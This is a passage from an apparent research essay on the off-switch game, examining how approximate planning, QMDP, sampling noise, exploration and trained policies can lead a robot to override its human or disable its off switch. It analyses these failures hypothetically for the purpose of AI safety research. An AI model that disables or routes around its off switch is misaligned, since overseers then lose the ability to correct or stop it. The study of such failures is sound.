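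Neth points out that a robot in this position may still value information. At q = 2%, it would be willing to hear Alice's answer if it could then decide for itself, but it would book the hotel even if she vetoed it, because it calculates that a vetoed hotel is still worth about 2.8 points on average. At q = 1%, a vetoed hotel is worth −0.8 points, so the robot would not book it.

Neth considers the objection that a robot should not always defer to someone who gives unreliable answers. If the robot's prior belief is reasonable, booking the hotel is reasonable too. Neth replies that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to get that prior right. With even slightly unreliable replies, the robot's behaviour depends on its prior, and specifying a good prior over human preferences is presumably as hard as specifying the preferences themselves. This is a strong reason not to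 treat the theorem as a guarantee, although the unsure robot's limit of 31% shows that an uncertain robot can tolerate considerable unreliability.

### Approximations that favour obedience

Approximate inference doesn't always make a robot less obedient. Milli and colleagues compare three ways for a robot to learn an objective from a human's orders. The first averages over all the objectives the robot considers possible. This is optimal if the robot's model is correct, but it can take a lot of computation in complex environments. The second needs less computation and picks the single most probable objective, given the orders and the robot's prior belief. The third ignores the prior and picks the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the objective under which the orders would have been most likely.

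The third method gives the most obedient robot at the start. If the designers cap the size of the estimate, this robot follows the human's first order whenever some possible objective would make that order the best action. It also follows any first order that a robot using either of the other methods would follow. The most-probable-objective robot may disobey a first order that the optimal robot would follow.

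A robot that uses maximum likelihood also doesn't need to know how noisy the human is. In this model, the probability of an order depends on the objective's parameters divided by β. A robot with the wrong β therefore estimates parameters that are all too large or all too small by the same factor, which doesn't change which action scores highest. The optimal robot needs β to decide how much weight to give the orders relative to its prior. Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the approximation, in addition to the fact that it takes less computation.

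The maximum likelihood robot plans on a single guess, but its obedience is consistent with the case against best-guess planners because the two games differ in timing. In the game that Milli and colleagues study, the robot forms its guess after receiving the order, and the guess reflects the order. In the off-switch game, the robot chooses before the human replies, and it can choose to make the reply ineffective. A robot that always follows a first order it receives may still see no gain in keeping the human able to give one.

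The robot also becomes less obedient as it receives more orders. Its estimate improves, and eventually it follows only the orders that are best for the human. This is desirable if the robot's model is right, and Milli and colleagues show that the robot then achieves more than one that always obeys.

In "Should Robots Be Obedient?", Milli et al. propose a trial period to guard against a wrong model. During the trial, the robot obeys every order and checks whether its own estimate would have led it to follow the first order it received in each situation. A maximum likelihood robot with a good model should nearly always pass this test, so frequent failures suggest that its model lacks something the human cares about, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the trial period when features were missing, and equally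 well when none were. The test relies on a property of the approximation, and Milli et al. know of no similarly simple test for the optimal robot.

### Overconfidence in trained systems

Much current inference relies on neural networks trained on simulated data to produce a belief directly from observations. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) reports a 2022 finding that common algorithms of this kind can give overconfident beliefs unless their users take special care. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, find that the beliefs are often overconfident when there are few simulations to train on. They trained the network against the worst case among distributions close to the training data, which reduced overconfidence on standard test problems.

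The network in *OneFlowSBI* (2026) was well calibrated on most of its test problems, slightly overconfident on one, and clearly overconfident on another, where the data included 92 irrelevant, very noisy measurements. None of these problems involves human preferences, but a robot that learns what someone wants from a few observations, many of them irrelevant, would face both of the conditions that led to overconfidence here.

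The evidence from language models is more directly relevant. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models had to work out which object a description referred to and could ask for clarification. GPT-5-mini asked in 13% of cases and Qwen-72B in 24%, and the models' confidence stayed high throughout. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three methods of getting agents to state their confidence. Under all three, stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate. The scores still helped to rank cases by certainty, but the off-switch decision requires the actual amount of uncertainty, because the robot has to compare σ² with 2β|μ|.

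In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on conversations in which a user's earlier preference might no longer hold. For example, a user who once preferred savoury food mentions exploring local bakeries. When the preference had become uncertain, people chose replies that simply acted on it only 8.5% of the time. But acting on it was the main strategy in 59% of the models' replies, and only 37% of the replies used a strategy that people found acceptable.

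The models could often recognise a better reply. In the uncertain cases, they picked an acceptable reply 82% of the time when choosing from four candidates, two of which were acceptable. In four of the models, the researchers could also tell from internal activity whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised, with about 80% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Strengthening or removing this signal hardly changed the replies. These models resemble a robot that has a reasonable belief but acts on a single best guess.

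Instructions and examples in the prompt mostly made the models more cautious in all cases, including those where the preference was settled. Rewarding the model during training when its internal choice of strategy matched what people prefer worked better, raising the share of acceptable strategies from 55.5% to 65.5% compared with the best standard training method.

Other tests find the opposite error. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on structured problems, such as scheduling meetings or choosing an apartment for a group, in which some preferences were unknown. In some problems, one choice was best whatever the missing preference was, so there was no need to ask. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in about 93% of the problems. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in problems where it should simply have acted, as were 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 errors.

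These problems state the remaining possibilities and list asking as a permitted answer, whereas the models in the conversations had to notice for themselves that a preference was in doubt. The wording of the task also had a large effect. On another set of paired problems, where only one problem in each pair called for action, GPT-6-Astra got both right 77% of the time. This rose to 98% when the prompt described the required form of the answer more explicitly. The change added no information about anyone's preferences, so missing evidence can't explain all the earlier mistakes.

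## Truncated and sampled search

A robot with the right belief and the right model of the human can still misjudge what waiting is worth because of how it searches. In the one-round game, the robot can compare its options by computing a single integral. But if the human's reply comes several steps later, or an act's value depends on what happens afterwards, the robot has to search possible futures, which grow exponentially in number with each added step. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) proves that computing the value of perfect information in decision problems with many steps is NP-complete, even if the decision-maker never forgets anything. No known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently, so planners take shortcuts.

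### A search that stops before the reply

Truncated search looks a limited number of steps ahead and estimates the value of everything beyond them. The simplest estimate is zero. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) uses the standard definition of planning over a fixed number of steps, which sets the value to zero when no steps are left.

If the human takes longer to answer than the robot looks ahead, the robot's search includes the value μ of overriding but no value from deferring. The robot therefore overrides whenever μ is positive, however uncertain it is about that value.

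A large deference margin does not protect against this error. Let U be uniform from −990 to 1010, so that μ is 10. A rational human would approve 50.5% of the time, with an average gain of 505 when they do, which makes deferring worth about 255. The robot values deferring at zero, so it takes the option worth 10 and loses about 245 units. The planning error equals the entire value of deferring, so it grows with the margin.

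Looking further ahead doesn't help until the search reaches the human's reply. If the human replies after five steps, a four-step search makes the same mistake as a one-step search.

A better estimate of the remainder can help much sooner. The robot defers as long as its estimate for deferring is above μ. In the example just given, the estimate could be 96% too low and the robot would still defer. For the unsure hotel robot it could be 44% too low, and for the confident one only 1.2%. If the estimate is μ itself, which is what the robot would get by acting on its present belief, deferring ties with overriding, and any discount on later rewards then makes the robot override.

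Even a search that includes the human's reply can go wrong if it stops before the consequences the human cares about. Suppose the unsure robot's hotel gives Alice 60 points of pleasure at once and a bill later, which costs her between 0 and 100 points. U is then uniform from −40 to 60, as before. A search that stops before the bill values booking at 60. It correctly predicts that Alice will approve 60% of the time, so it values deferring at 36. It counts her veto as a loss of 60 points because it leaves out the bill, which is her reason for vetoing. If the bill came before the pleasure, the same search would value both options below zero, and the robot would switch itself off.

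In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a machine never sees the full state of the world and has to act on a belief about it. Some POMDP planners save effort by ignoring observations. With three possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about 60 million histories after ten steps, but a planner that ignores the observations has to consider only 59,049 action sequences. According to Laouar and colleagues, when there are many possible observations, many planners build shallow search trees and produce plans that miss long-term consequences.

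The paper's own planner ignores an observation when using it would raise the expected value by less than a chosen fraction, κ. The total loss has a proven limit proportional to κ. In simulations, the planner outperformed others on several standard problems because it could use the computation it saved to look further ahead.

In a version of the hotel example, Rob hears Alice's answer and then decides for itself whether to book. Her answer raises the confident robot's expected value from 40 to 40.5, a gain of about 1.2% of the total. With κ at 2%, the planner ignores the answer, so the confident robot has no reason to ask for it. The half-point loss is within the guarantee. The unsure robot would still listen, since Alice's answer accounts for 44% of its expected value. The rule is therefore designed to ignore the human's answer in the cases where the robot is most confident.

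*Monte Carlo tree search*, which AssistanceZero also uses, has a related weakness. It simulates many possible futures and runs more simulations of actions that have done well so far. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) points out that information-gathering actions often get too few simulations, because they delay the reward and their benefit shows up only after the planner finds the right way to use the information.

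If Rob's early simulations use random actions after Alice's answer, asking scores 5 on average for the unsure robot and booking at once scores 10, so the search concentrates on booking. With unlimited time the search would correct this, but a real planner may stop before then. The original off-switch game avoids the problem because the human makes the remaining choice after the robot defers.

### Counting on information that never arrives

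Another shortcut is to plan as if all uncertainty will end after the next step. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced this method, which researchers call QMDP. The planner first works out what each action would be worth in every possible state if it knew the state. It then averages those values over its belief:

estimated value of an action = Σ (probability of the state) × (value of the action if the state were known)

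This takes far less computation than solving the full problem. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a survey, explains that the method assumes partial observability disappears after one step, and that the result is never lower than the true value. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives the intuition that having less information cannot lead to a better solution.

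QMDP gives the right answer when the robot has only the three moves of the off-switch game. It correctly values overriding at μ and deferring to a rational human at E[max(U, 0)]. It goes wrong if the robot can also disable the switch now and decide about the act later, because it assumes the robot will know U by then and perform the act only if U is positive. But once the robot has disabled the switch and stopped consulting the human, it learns nothing more about U and has to decide using the belief it already has.

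| Option | Unsure robot: exact value | Unsure robot: QMDP | Confident robot: exact value | Confident robot: QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Ask Alice | 18 | 18 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Disable the switch, decide later | 10 | 18 | 40 | 40.5 |

The error in the last row is E[max(U, 0)] − max(μ, 0), which equals the deference margin when the human is rational, so it cancels the advantage of asking, whatever the robot believes. More uncertainty raises the margin and the error by the same amount. The robot with a belief from −990 to 1010 would value disabling the switch at 255, when it is worth 10.

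Since the two options tie, anything that lowers the value of asking makes a robot using QMDP disable the switch. If Alice is noisily rational with β = 10, asking is worth about 16.5 to the unsure robot, while the QMDP value of disabling the switch is still 18. A small penalty for waiting would have the same effect.

*Value-Function Approximations* also proposes the *fast informed bound*, a refinement that takes some account of what the machine will observe and generally overestimates less than QMDP does. It improves on QMDP when the state can change unpredictably between steps, because it makes the planner commit to one plan for all the states that might follow. Here it would still give 18, because what Alice wants doesn't change, so the planner can still pick a separate plan for each value of U.

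Programs that play card games often make the same mistake in a different way. They sample a complete deal that fits what they have seen, solve it as if all the cards lay face up, repeat this many times and choose the move with the best average result. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024) describe the resulting error, called *strategy fusion*, in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*. The search uses a different plan for each sampled deal, although the player can't tell those deals apart and so must use the same plan for all of them.

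Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player can leave for a payoff of −0.6. Otherwise the first player makes a throw that the second player can't see. Playing has an average payoff of 0. The search solves each throw separately, as if the second player could see it, so it finds that the first player always loses 1 by playing and should leave.

For the unsure hotel robot, a sampled world is a value of U. The search finds a plan that disables the switch and then books if the sample is 30, or doesn't book if it is −20. The average over many samples is again 18, but Rob could follow this plan only if it knew U.

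Arjonilla and colleagues reduce the error by postponing when the search starts treating the world as known. Until then, the search must choose the same action in all the worlds that the player can't distinguish. They prove that postponing longer never makes strategy fusion worse, that postponing long enough always helps, and that postponing to the end of a finite game removes it. In the hotel example, one extra step is enough, because Rob must then decide whether to book without knowing U, and the value of disabling the switch drops to 10. If Rob could delay the booking for longer than the search postpones, the value would return to 18.

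*A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) illustrates how much hidden information can matter to a search. Its program for the card game gin rummy re-dealt the unseen cards at random before each simulation and never won more than 26% of its games against a fixed rule-based opponent. A version that could read the opponent's cards won 85%. A planner that wrongly expects to see the cards after its next move would overestimate its prospects, because it would rate them as if it could read the cards when it actually has to play without seeing them.

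The assumption behind QMDP is sometimes reasonable. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, used QMDP for robot arms that help people pick up objects or eat. The user steers the arm with a joystick, and the robot has to infer which object or bite of food the user wants. In both tasks, users reached their goals faster and with less steering than with a robot that waited to help until it was confident of a single goal. In the feeding task, the robot that waited helped only 31% of the time.

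Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that a robot using this method never acts to gather information. They argue that it doesn't need to, because the user keeps revealing the goal by continuing to steer. They also cite earlier work in which people were frustrated when a machine treated them as an oracle to question.

This argument holds only if the robot keeps receiving information whatever it does, and disabling an off switch can stop that information. In the experiments, the robot planned as if the user would provide no more input and it would finish the task alone, which made the calculation simpler and less dependent on a model of the user. A robot that plans this way would calculate no loss from disconnecting the joystick. The experiments didn't test this because the robots had no way to disconnect it.

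QMDP is still in use. *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) applies it in a system that physically nudges people while they learn a movement, though that system acts on one state drawn from its belief, much like Thompson sampling. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) objects that QMDP makes any reduction in uncertainty "merely incidental". That is a serious defect in a robot that has to decide whether to keep a human informed and in charge. Still, *Value-Function Approximations* notes that QMDP robots sometimes choose to investigate. In the three-move game, they defer whenever an exact planner would.

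### Sampling noise

Most planners estimate an expected value by averaging over random samples, so the estimate is noisy. This noise can make the comparison come out wrong by chance, even when the search looks far enough ahead and rests on no false assumptions about what the robot will learn.

Suppose the robot draws 100 values of U to estimate what booking is worth, and another 100 to estimate what deferring to a rational Alice is worth. For the confident robot, the estimate for deferring is higher by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the robot overrides about 45% of the time and its choice is nearly random. For the unsure robot, the average difference is 8 and the standard deviation about 3.5, so it overrides about 1% of the time.

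The robot needs four times as many samples to halve the noise, so the number required grows with the inverse square of the margin. The confident robot needs about 35,000 samples per option to reduce its rate of overriding to 1%.

With 44 samples, the confident robot could prefer deferring 99% of the time if it used the same samples to evaluate both deferring and booking. As in the proof of the theorem, deferring to a rational human is at least as good as either alternative for every value of U, so its average over shared samples can never be lower than theirs. Deferring and booking tie only if every sample is positive. For the confident robot, the chance of this is 0.9 to the power of the number of samples, which is just under 1% for 44 samples.

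| Belief | Margin Δ | Overrides with 100 separate samples per option | Separate samples per option needed for 1% | Shared samples needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure robot | 8 | 1% | 104 | 10 |
| Confident robot | 0.5 | 45% | 35,000 | 44 |
| Normal, μ = 3, σ = 1 | 0.00038 | 50% | 74 million | 3,400 |

The last column counts every tie as a failure. A robot that defers when options tie would do better than the column shows, and would never override by chance, even with one sample.

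Sharing samples doesn't make either estimate more accurate. With 100 samples, the confident robot's estimate of booking's value is still typically off by almost 3 points, nearly six times the margin. This doesn't change the decision because the estimate for deferring is off by almost the same amount in the same direction, so the errors mostly cancel when the robot compares the two.

The guarantee depends on a rational human. A noisily rational Alice sometimes refuses a good hotel, and deferring looks worse than booking in samples where she is likely to do so. The robot can therefore wrongly estimate that booking is better, even with shared samples. With β = 5, the confident robot's margin falls to about 0.18. If it uses 100 shared samples and the exact probability that Alice approves at each of them, it overrides about 11% of the time, compared with 48% for separate samples.

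The same principle applies to comparing planning methods. *Value-Function Approximations* tested several methods on a maze problem, starting each from the same 2,000 beliefs. Each method's average score was uncertain by about 2 points either way. A gap of 1.54 between two methods was still statistically significant, because the difference was calculated separately for each starting belief, which removed the variation the methods shared.

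Whether a planner uses the same samples for every move can depend on a detail of its design. The card-playing search that Arjonilla and colleagues start from tries every move in each sampled world, so all the moves share the same samples. Their improved version tries only one move per sample, because the number of move sequences grows exponentially with depth and trying them all would take too many evaluations. It gives up shared samples to reduce strategy fusion. Shared samples and reduced strategy fusion both matter for a robot with an off switch. The original method compares asking and booking well, but it values "disable the switch, decide later" at max(U, 0) in every sample, exactly as it values asking, so more samples would never separate disabling from asking.

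### Many ways to act and one way to ask

So far the robot has considered one act. A real planner may consider hundreds, and its estimate of each will be somewhat too high or too low. When it picks the act with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated.

Suppose Rob can immediately book any of 20 hotels, each worth 40, or first ask Alice about one of them. Asking is worth 40.5. Each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which would take the confident robot about 3,300 samples per option to achieve. The highest of the 20 booking errors averages about 0.93, so the best-looking booking appears to be worth about 40.93 on average, more than asking, even though each individual estimate is unbiased.

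Rob would ask 76% of the time with one hotel to choose from, but asks only 22% of the time with 20. The effect keeps growing slowly as the list gets longer. With 1,000 hotels, the highest error averages 1.62.

Kelidari and colleagues mention the same effect in their own results. They saved copies of their card-playing program during training, selected the one with the highest win rate against the expert, and measured it again over 2,000 games. They warn that the reported figures still carry "the optimism of a chosen maximum".

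The bias arises because Rob has more options for booking than for asking. If Rob could ask about any of the 20 hotels, with separate noise in each estimate, picking the highest estimate would inflate the apparent value of asking as much as that of booking. Rob would then ask roughly nine times in ten. The bias also disappears if all the booking estimates share the same error, since picking the highest one then doesn't favor overestimated hotels. It is strongest for a robot that evaluates many different acts separately and has a single, general way to consult the human.

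In a deep search the bias can build up, because the planner takes the highest estimate again at every later step. A robot that has overridden the human usually still has many choices, while one that has switched itself off has none, so the overestimates collect on the branches where the robot stays in control.

### When one step ahead is enough

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, identifies a class of assistance games in which a planner can make the QMDP assumption, that its uncertainty will end after one step, and still play perfectly. In each round the human acts first, and the robot sees the action before it responds. If the human's action can reveal exactly what the goal is, the assumption is true.

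In their example, a human and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and each player adds one more. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The team gets a point for each correct block and loses a point for each wrong one.

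A standard goal-inferring robot interprets the human's action as if the human were working alone. A perfectly rational human who wants the low shape will always place a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape will do so half the time, since the order doesn't matter. If the robot starts with probability p on the low shape and sees a block go at the side, its belief in the low shape rises to

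2p / (1 + p)

and no higher, however rational it takes the human to be. When p is below one third, the result is below one half. The robot then puts its block on top and completes the tall shape.

The human can't stop the robot from building the tall shape. With p at 20%, a block at the side raises the robot's belief only to 33%, while a block on top convinces it that the tall shape is the goal. It builds the tall shape in both cases. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term. The robot updates its belief correctly by Bayes' rule and plans exactly for that belief, but its model of the human is wrong, because the human has a reason to use the move as a signal.

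This can be fixed by modeling the human as a teacher who expects the robot to interpret actions in the standard way and to choose its response with some noise. Suppose the human wants the tall shape, p is 20%, and the noise in the choice of the robot they imagine is β = 1. Placing a block on top has an expected score of 1.76, because the robot will very probably put the next one at the side. Placing it at the side scores 1.32, because the robot might take this as a sign of the low shape. A fully rational human therefore always starts on top if they want the tall shape and at the side if they want the low one. A robot that knows this can infer the goal from a single move, whatever its prior belief.

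The noise in the imagined robot is essential. Without it, when p is below one third, the robot would complete the tall shape after either move, so a human who wants that shape would have no reason to prefer either move. As the noise decreases, the clearer signal has a smaller advantage, and the human has to respond more precisely to that advantage.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives an optimal strategy for the whole game under three conditions. Each goal must have signalling actions that the human would choose only for that goal. The team must still be able to achieve the best possible score when the human signals. Both players must be fully rational in the limit. They call games that meet the first two conditions in this limit *action-separable*. Computing the strategy then takes about as much work as planning with a known goal. They leave for future work the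 case where one action suits several goals, so that the human's move only narrows the possibilities.

Real people make noisier choices than this. By the paper's formulas, if the human in the example chooses with noise β = 1, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the low shape from 20% to only 31%, and the robot still builds the wrong shape. The belief passes 50% only if β is below about 0.37.

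The human may also not be teaching. Suppose the robot's 20% is well calibrated and the human just works on the task, choosing either order when both are fine. The standard robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The robot that expects teaching misreads every human who wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side, so it is right only 60% of the time. Earlier work raised similar concerns about sensitivity to the model of the human. Lazarski and Fisac answer that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do, whether or not its model is accurate, and so gives them more control over the result. This is true in the example, since a person who learns the convention can get either shape from that robot, while the standard robot never builds the low one.

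The paper calls a robot *corrigible* if it responds to human actions in this way. The paper's games have no off switch, and the robot has no move that would stop it from seeing what the human does next. In the off-switch game, the robot moves first and can prevent the human's reply by disabling the switch. The one-step assumption is correct if the robot defers to a rational human, because the robot learns everything it needs to know from the human's reply. If the robot disables the switch, it gets no reply, so the assumption overstates what it will know when it has to decide.

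## Reinforcement learning and trained policies

A planner that searches estimates the value of the human's reply, even if poorly. A trained policy may never do this. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a neural network over many episodes so that choices that brought more reward become more likely. The resulting network, called an *amortized policy*, maps observations straight to actions, so the robot does no fresh calculation when it decides. It will defer only if deferring earned more reward than the alternatives during training.

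### Learning to defer from reward

Suppose Rob plays the hotel game repeatedly, with a new hotel in each episode whose value U is drawn from Rob's belief distribution. Rob receives U if the booking goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. In the version where Rob is unsure, asking yields 18 points on average and booking at once yields 10, so an agent that favors actions with higher average reward will learn to ask, even without a model of Alice.

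All the evidence for asking comes from bad hotels, which the confident robot meets in only 10% of episodes. Asking gains an average of half a point per episode, but the standard deviation of rewards between episodes is about 28 points, so the gain is hard to detect. With a normal belief of mean 3 and standard deviation 1, only 0.13% of acts are bad, so a learner that acts 1,000 times without asking has a 26% chance of seeing no bad act, and therefore no evidence that asking is better.

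Many algorithms also discourage asking after a veto, because they compare each reward with the recent average and make a choice less likely if its reward fell short. The confident robot's average is about 40, so a vetoed proposal, which earns 0, falls short by about 40. Booking a bad hotel earns −5 on average and falls short by about 45, which makes booking less likely by slightly more. The policy learns to ask only because the shortfall from booking is larger.

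Reinforcement learning needs as many samples as sampled search, but each of the confident robot's 35,000 samples per option is a whole episode. A planner can avoid most of this sampling by evaluating both options on the same values of U. A learner can do that only in a simulator that replays episodes, because Rob can't both ask Alice about a hotel and book it without asking.

Small margins slow learning even without noise. Take a policy that chooses only between deferring and overriding, and that defers with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is a number that training adjusts. The average reward is the value of overriding plus pΔ, and its slope with respect to x is

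p(1 − p)Δ

An algorithm that follows this slope therefore learns at a speed proportional to Δ. The confident robot needs 16 times as many steps as the unsure one to raise its chance of asking from 50% to any given higher level. The factor p(1 − p) also makes early mistakes hard to undo. A policy that has drifted to overriding 99% of the time learns about 25 times more slowly than one still at 50%.

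Rare cases are also at a disadvantage because a network uses the same weights in every situation, so what it learns in common situations carries over to rare ones, even where it doesn't fit. Suppose waiting for Alice lowers Rob's score by 1 point, and 95% of his training episodes are like the confident robot's and 5% like the unsure robot's. Asking then loses half a point in the common episodes and gains 7 in the rare ones. If the network doesn't yet distinguish them, asking lowers its average score by 0.125 points, so it learns always to book. Learning to distinguish them would add only 0.35 points per episode on average.

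### Randomness kept for exploration

A learner has to try options that currently look worse, or it may never find out that they are better. Many algorithms therefore choose at random, with probabilities that favour the options with higher estimated values:

probability of an option ∝ exp(value / temperature)

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) use this rule to train near-optimal agents. They start with a policy that chooses almost uniformly and slowly lower the temperature, so that the network can learn the values before settling on one policy. Designers usually find a good cooling schedule by trial and error.

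If the temperature stays above zero, the robot sometimes overrides even when its values are exactly right.

| Temperature | Confident robot overrides | Unsure robot overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 28% |
| 1 | 38% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | practically never |

To override less than 1% of the time, the robot needs a temperature below about Δ/4.6, which is 1.7 for the unsure robot and 0.11 for the confident one. A temperature that makes overriding rare in one decision can make it almost as likely as deferring in another.

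Having more ways to act makes the robot ask less often, as it also does when estimates are noisy. If the confident robot can book any of 20 hotels, each worth 40, or ask about one first, which is worth 40.5, it asks only 8% of the time at temperature 1, compared with 62% if there were one hotel.

Under a simpler rule, the robot usually picks the option that looks best, but with some small probability it picks one uniformly at random. If that probability is 3% and there are three options, the robot overrides in 1% of decisions, whatever the margin. This is better than temperature 1 for the confident robot and worse for the unsure one.

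Designers can remove the randomness after training by making the robot always take the most probable option, unless they want it to keep learning while in use. Some algorithms also add a bonus for randomness to the reward. If the bonus is the temperature times the entropy (a standard measure of randomness) of the choice, the exponential rule is the best policy for the modified reward, so further training won't reduce the overrides.

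### Policies with memory

So far the policy has learned one fixed answer. A useful assistant would ask more often when the evidence about this person leaves more doubt. Networks with memory can learn to do this, and there is a good theoretical argument that they should approach Bayes-optimal behaviour.

In the recipe that Ortega and colleagues describe, the trainer draws a task at random, lets the network play an episode without telling it which task it is in, adjusts the weights, clears the memory and draws again. Over many episodes, the average reward for an action after a given history h approaches

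Σ (probability of the task given h) × (value of the action in that task)

which is the quantity an exact Bayesian would compute. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule, since the training episodes that share a history already contain the tasks in the right proportions.

For example, suppose Alice is choosy in half of the training episodes, with U uniform from −40 to 60, and easy to please in the other half, with U uniform from −10 to 90. Before Rob decides, he sees whether she liked an earlier hotel of the same kind. Alice dislikes 40% of hotels when she is choosy and 10% when she is easy to please, so she is choosy in 80% of the episodes where she disliked the earlier hotel. In those episodes, asking brings 22.5 on average and booking brings 16. After a like, the averages are 31.5 and 28. A network that learns these four averages asks in both cases. The advantage of asking over booking is 6.5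 after a dislike and 3.5 after a like, the same as for a Bayesian who updates on what Alice said.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 small tasks whose optimal solutions they could compute. In ten tasks a network predicted the next item in a random sequence, and in the other four it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

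For the slot machines, however, the researchers compared total rewards rather than choices, because several policies can be optimal. Their measure therefore penalizes a wrong choice only by how much it reduces reward. A policy that overrides whenever the margin is tiny would score almost perfectly, and would also satisfy a bound on control error.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) used tasks closer to the off-switch game, in which an agent can give up some reward for information before it acts. In one task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it finds the treasure. It can also give up 1 point to listen for an unreliable clue. Standard memory networks came close to the optimal reward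 in the easier versions but fell short in the hardest one, where the clues were less reliable and the tiger moved.

In another task, one of ten slot machines pays 5 and the rest pay 1. An eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount identifies the good machine, so a payout of 0.3 means machine 3. The standard network learned to try the eleventh machine first but then failed to use its payout consistently. For a robot with an off switch, this would be like learning to consult the human without learning what the reply means. This failure can't happen in the original game because the human's reply decides the outcome.

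Kuo and colleagues got near-optimal results on both tasks by training one part of the network to predict upcoming observations and rewards, and another part to choose actions from the resulting summary. The summary did not match the Bayesian belief any more closely when the reward signal also trained the predictive part. This suggests that training on reward alone can be a poor way to produce accurate beliefs, even when a network has enough capacity to represent them.

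The agent also has a strong reason to seek information in these tasks. Opening a door at random loses 45 points on average, while listening loses 1. Success here doesn't show whether training would produce the right choice when the options differ by only half a point in a decision worth 40.

The theory also assumes that training finds the best policy. Ortega and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, since it depends on the network, its memory and the optimisation method. In the worst case, the number of distinct histories the network must handle grows exponentially with episode length. Mikulik and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent an optimal policy and training converges to it.

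The training reward also matters. Ortega and colleagues give a second recipe, in which the network imitates experts who know which task they are in. This produces Thompson sampling, which they describe as far easier to learn than Bayes-optimal behaviour. An expert who knows the value of every hotel has no need to ask Alice. If the experts book the good hotels and shut down otherwise, a network that imitates them will choose at random between booking and shutting down, and will never ask her.

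### Situations outside the training distribution

Even a perfectly trained policy is Bayes-optimal only for the distribution of tasks it was trained on. That distribution serves as the robot's prior belief, so the designers are choosing a prior even if they don't realize it.

If the training episodes contain no bad acts, asking and booking earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. The policy may come to book by chance and keep booking when bad hotels appear later. The policy lacks the protection that exact planning gives an overconfident robot, because it doesn't compute the value of asking in each new case.

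Experiments with memory networks have found limits of this kind. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), every network performed worse on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on a task involving a moving tiger, with clues that were right 70% of the time, and tested them with clues that were right 80% of the time. The standard network scored −25.6 on average, while the one with separate prediction scored −15.9, which was close to optimal. Better clues should make the task easier, but the standard network hadn't learned to give them more weight.

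*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) argues that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. It has probabilities for the cases in its prior but no separate response to unfamiliar situations. The paper proposes changes to training that make agents behave differently when they lack knowledge, and reports success on simple decision problems. A human's judgement about using an off switch is likely to be most useful in unfamiliar situations.

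### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Eli Bronstein and colleagues, is the largest test of learning in an assistance game. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, but only the human sees the blueprint. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks with ten block types, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change either makes and lose one for each wrong change, so the assistant has to infer the blueprint from what the human builds.

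Training needs far more episodes than people could play, so the researchers built models of the human. They recorded five people over 18 episodes and compared eight models. Those that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly, while those that only imitated people predicted better but built too slowly. The researchers got the best overall match by adding search to an imitation model. After ten minutes, this model had completed 75% of the house, compared with 80% for real people and 41% for imitation alone.

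The comparison of learning algorithms used houses that the assistant had never seen, with the plain imitation model as the human. PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns from reward without search, hardly helped.

| Assistant | Part of the goal the assistant built | Human actions | Goal completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 | 72.4% |
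| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 | 74.0% |
| The same, with an extra training signal for correct blocks | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |
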